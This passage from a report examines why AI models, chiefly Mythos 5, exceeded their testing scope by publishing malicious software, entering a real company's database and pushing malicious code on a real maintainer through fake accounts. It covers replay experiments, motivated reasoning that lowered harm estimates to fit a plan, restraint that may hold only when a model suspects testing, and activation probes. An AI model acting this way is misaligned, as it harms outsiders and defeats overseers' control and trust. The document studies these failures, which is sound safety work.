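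It was a careless mistake, though. In replays without added information, the model questioned its permission only 1.5 percent of the time. When researchers asked who had granted that permission, the model always admitted that its actions were not permitted. It could have found the error by asking itself the same question. The operator's note gave an order as well as a fact, so the last row shows that the model obeyed, but not necessarily that it cared about the company.

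### Evidence explained away

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software and got into a real company's database while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these descriptions at face value and attributed the incidents to a mistaken belief. It withdrew that explanation in September, acknowledging that a model's statements about its beliefs are not enough to establish what it believes. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

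To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its steps.

This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies lacked the context that made a simulation plausible in the first place. A reasonable agent that has been told it is in a simulation should need strong evidence to change its mind. But such evidence adds up. Suppose the agent starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent observations, the odds are

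99 : 2⁷ = 99 : 128

which slightly favours the real internet. Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88 percent of its answers to researchers' questions. Less than 200 steps later, the figure was about 15 percent.

An agent could reply that a perfect simulation would produce the same observations, so none of them should change its mind. But that still leaves some chance of harming real people, which a well-meaning agent would take seriously. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, given that it had said it wouldn't if the target were real, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent. When the model's answer had admitted some possibility of harm, the same challenge led it to switch to claiming certainty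 56 percent of the time, and to stop or limit its actions only 7 percent of the time. The challenge contained no new evidence about the target, so the model seems to have adjusted its estimate to fit its plan.

Correcting the supposed error had mixed results. Stronger signs of a real system, introduced just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, with or without those signs. Only explicitly telling it that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of replays.

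A third model, an unreleased internal research model, behaved more like an agent with a false belief. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When it later recognized a real company, it stopped. In replays from that moment, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. The rate rose to 100 percent when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and fell to 0 when they began it with a statement that the situation was a simulation. The model's conclusion about whether the situation was real therefore controlled its behaviour, although it had reached that conclusion through a biased reading of the evidence.

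Accuracy and intent are separate by definition, but they may influence each other in practice, because a model that can accept failure has less reason to misread its situation. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more exercises on respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

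### When correct information did not help

The UK AISI incident of July 2026 also involved Mythos 5, but this time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute was unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

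Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulator. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. To the summary from just before the malicious submission, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

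With about four of the 16 added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued in each of 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The facts implied the same limit as this prohibition, so if ignorance had caused the attack, they should have been enough to stop it.

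Anthropic's flat statement about the live system did stop the original plan, which seems to conflict with this result. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to a course of action, and followed the model for only five turns. Järviniemi and colleagues placed theirs in a long summary, after the model had already prepared its attack, and followed it for up to 50 turns. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of cases when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Correct information may therefore have less effect as the model continues the task.

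Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

A direct question may also lead a model to work out something it would not otherwise consider. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. The knowledge could be available for answering a question but have no effect on the next action, like the grids that language models encoded but could not use for a new task.

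Järviniemi and colleagues favour a motivational explanation. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that a responsible exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so this target had to be part of the exercise. This argument assumes that the attack was the intended solution, which is what it is meant to prove.

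The pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it may have a simpler explanation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Because "simulated" was also the convenient answer here, the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would include tasks that a model could complete only if its surroundings were real.

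The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Many of those runs stayed within the testers' limits only by luck, like the robot that takes the right cup because that cup is nearest the sink. Several newer models rarely or never attacked, mostly citing the limits of the task or the harm. But they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so their restraint might not carry over to situations that look real.

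### What a reading of the activations could settle

Järviniemi and colleagues based their conclusions on what the models wrote and did, not on their activations. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify a model's own reasoning and answers. Anthropic examined activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description, and a "template lens" scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

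Both tools found faint signs of doubt in Mythos 5. In 44 of the 234 steps where it called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Representations of words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the autoencoder can make things up.

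The descriptions could also arise without a hidden belief. When Mythos 5 visited a genuine payment page, the autoencoder described a real payment page, but the activations would probably contain the features of such a page whatever the model had concluded about it. Researchers could check this by showing the model a convincing imitation. If the autoencoder described the imitation as real just as often, its descriptions would reflect how the page looked rather than a hidden belief.

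A well-controlled probe could have shown whether Mythos 5 still encoded the maintainer as a real person during the attack, not only when asked. If it did not, the model had lost track of its situation. If it did, researchers could amplify that encoding and see whether the model stopped, much as amplifying the instruction signal redirected a robot's hand. Neither assessment reports such an experiment.

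Even a clear result would not settle what the model intended. A model that encodes a person as real and attacks anyway might be indifferent to the harm, or might think it has permission, as Opus 4.7 did. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to find out whether the model encodes what its testers wanted and whether its actions depend on that. They would also need to agree on what counts as a belief, and Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about this.
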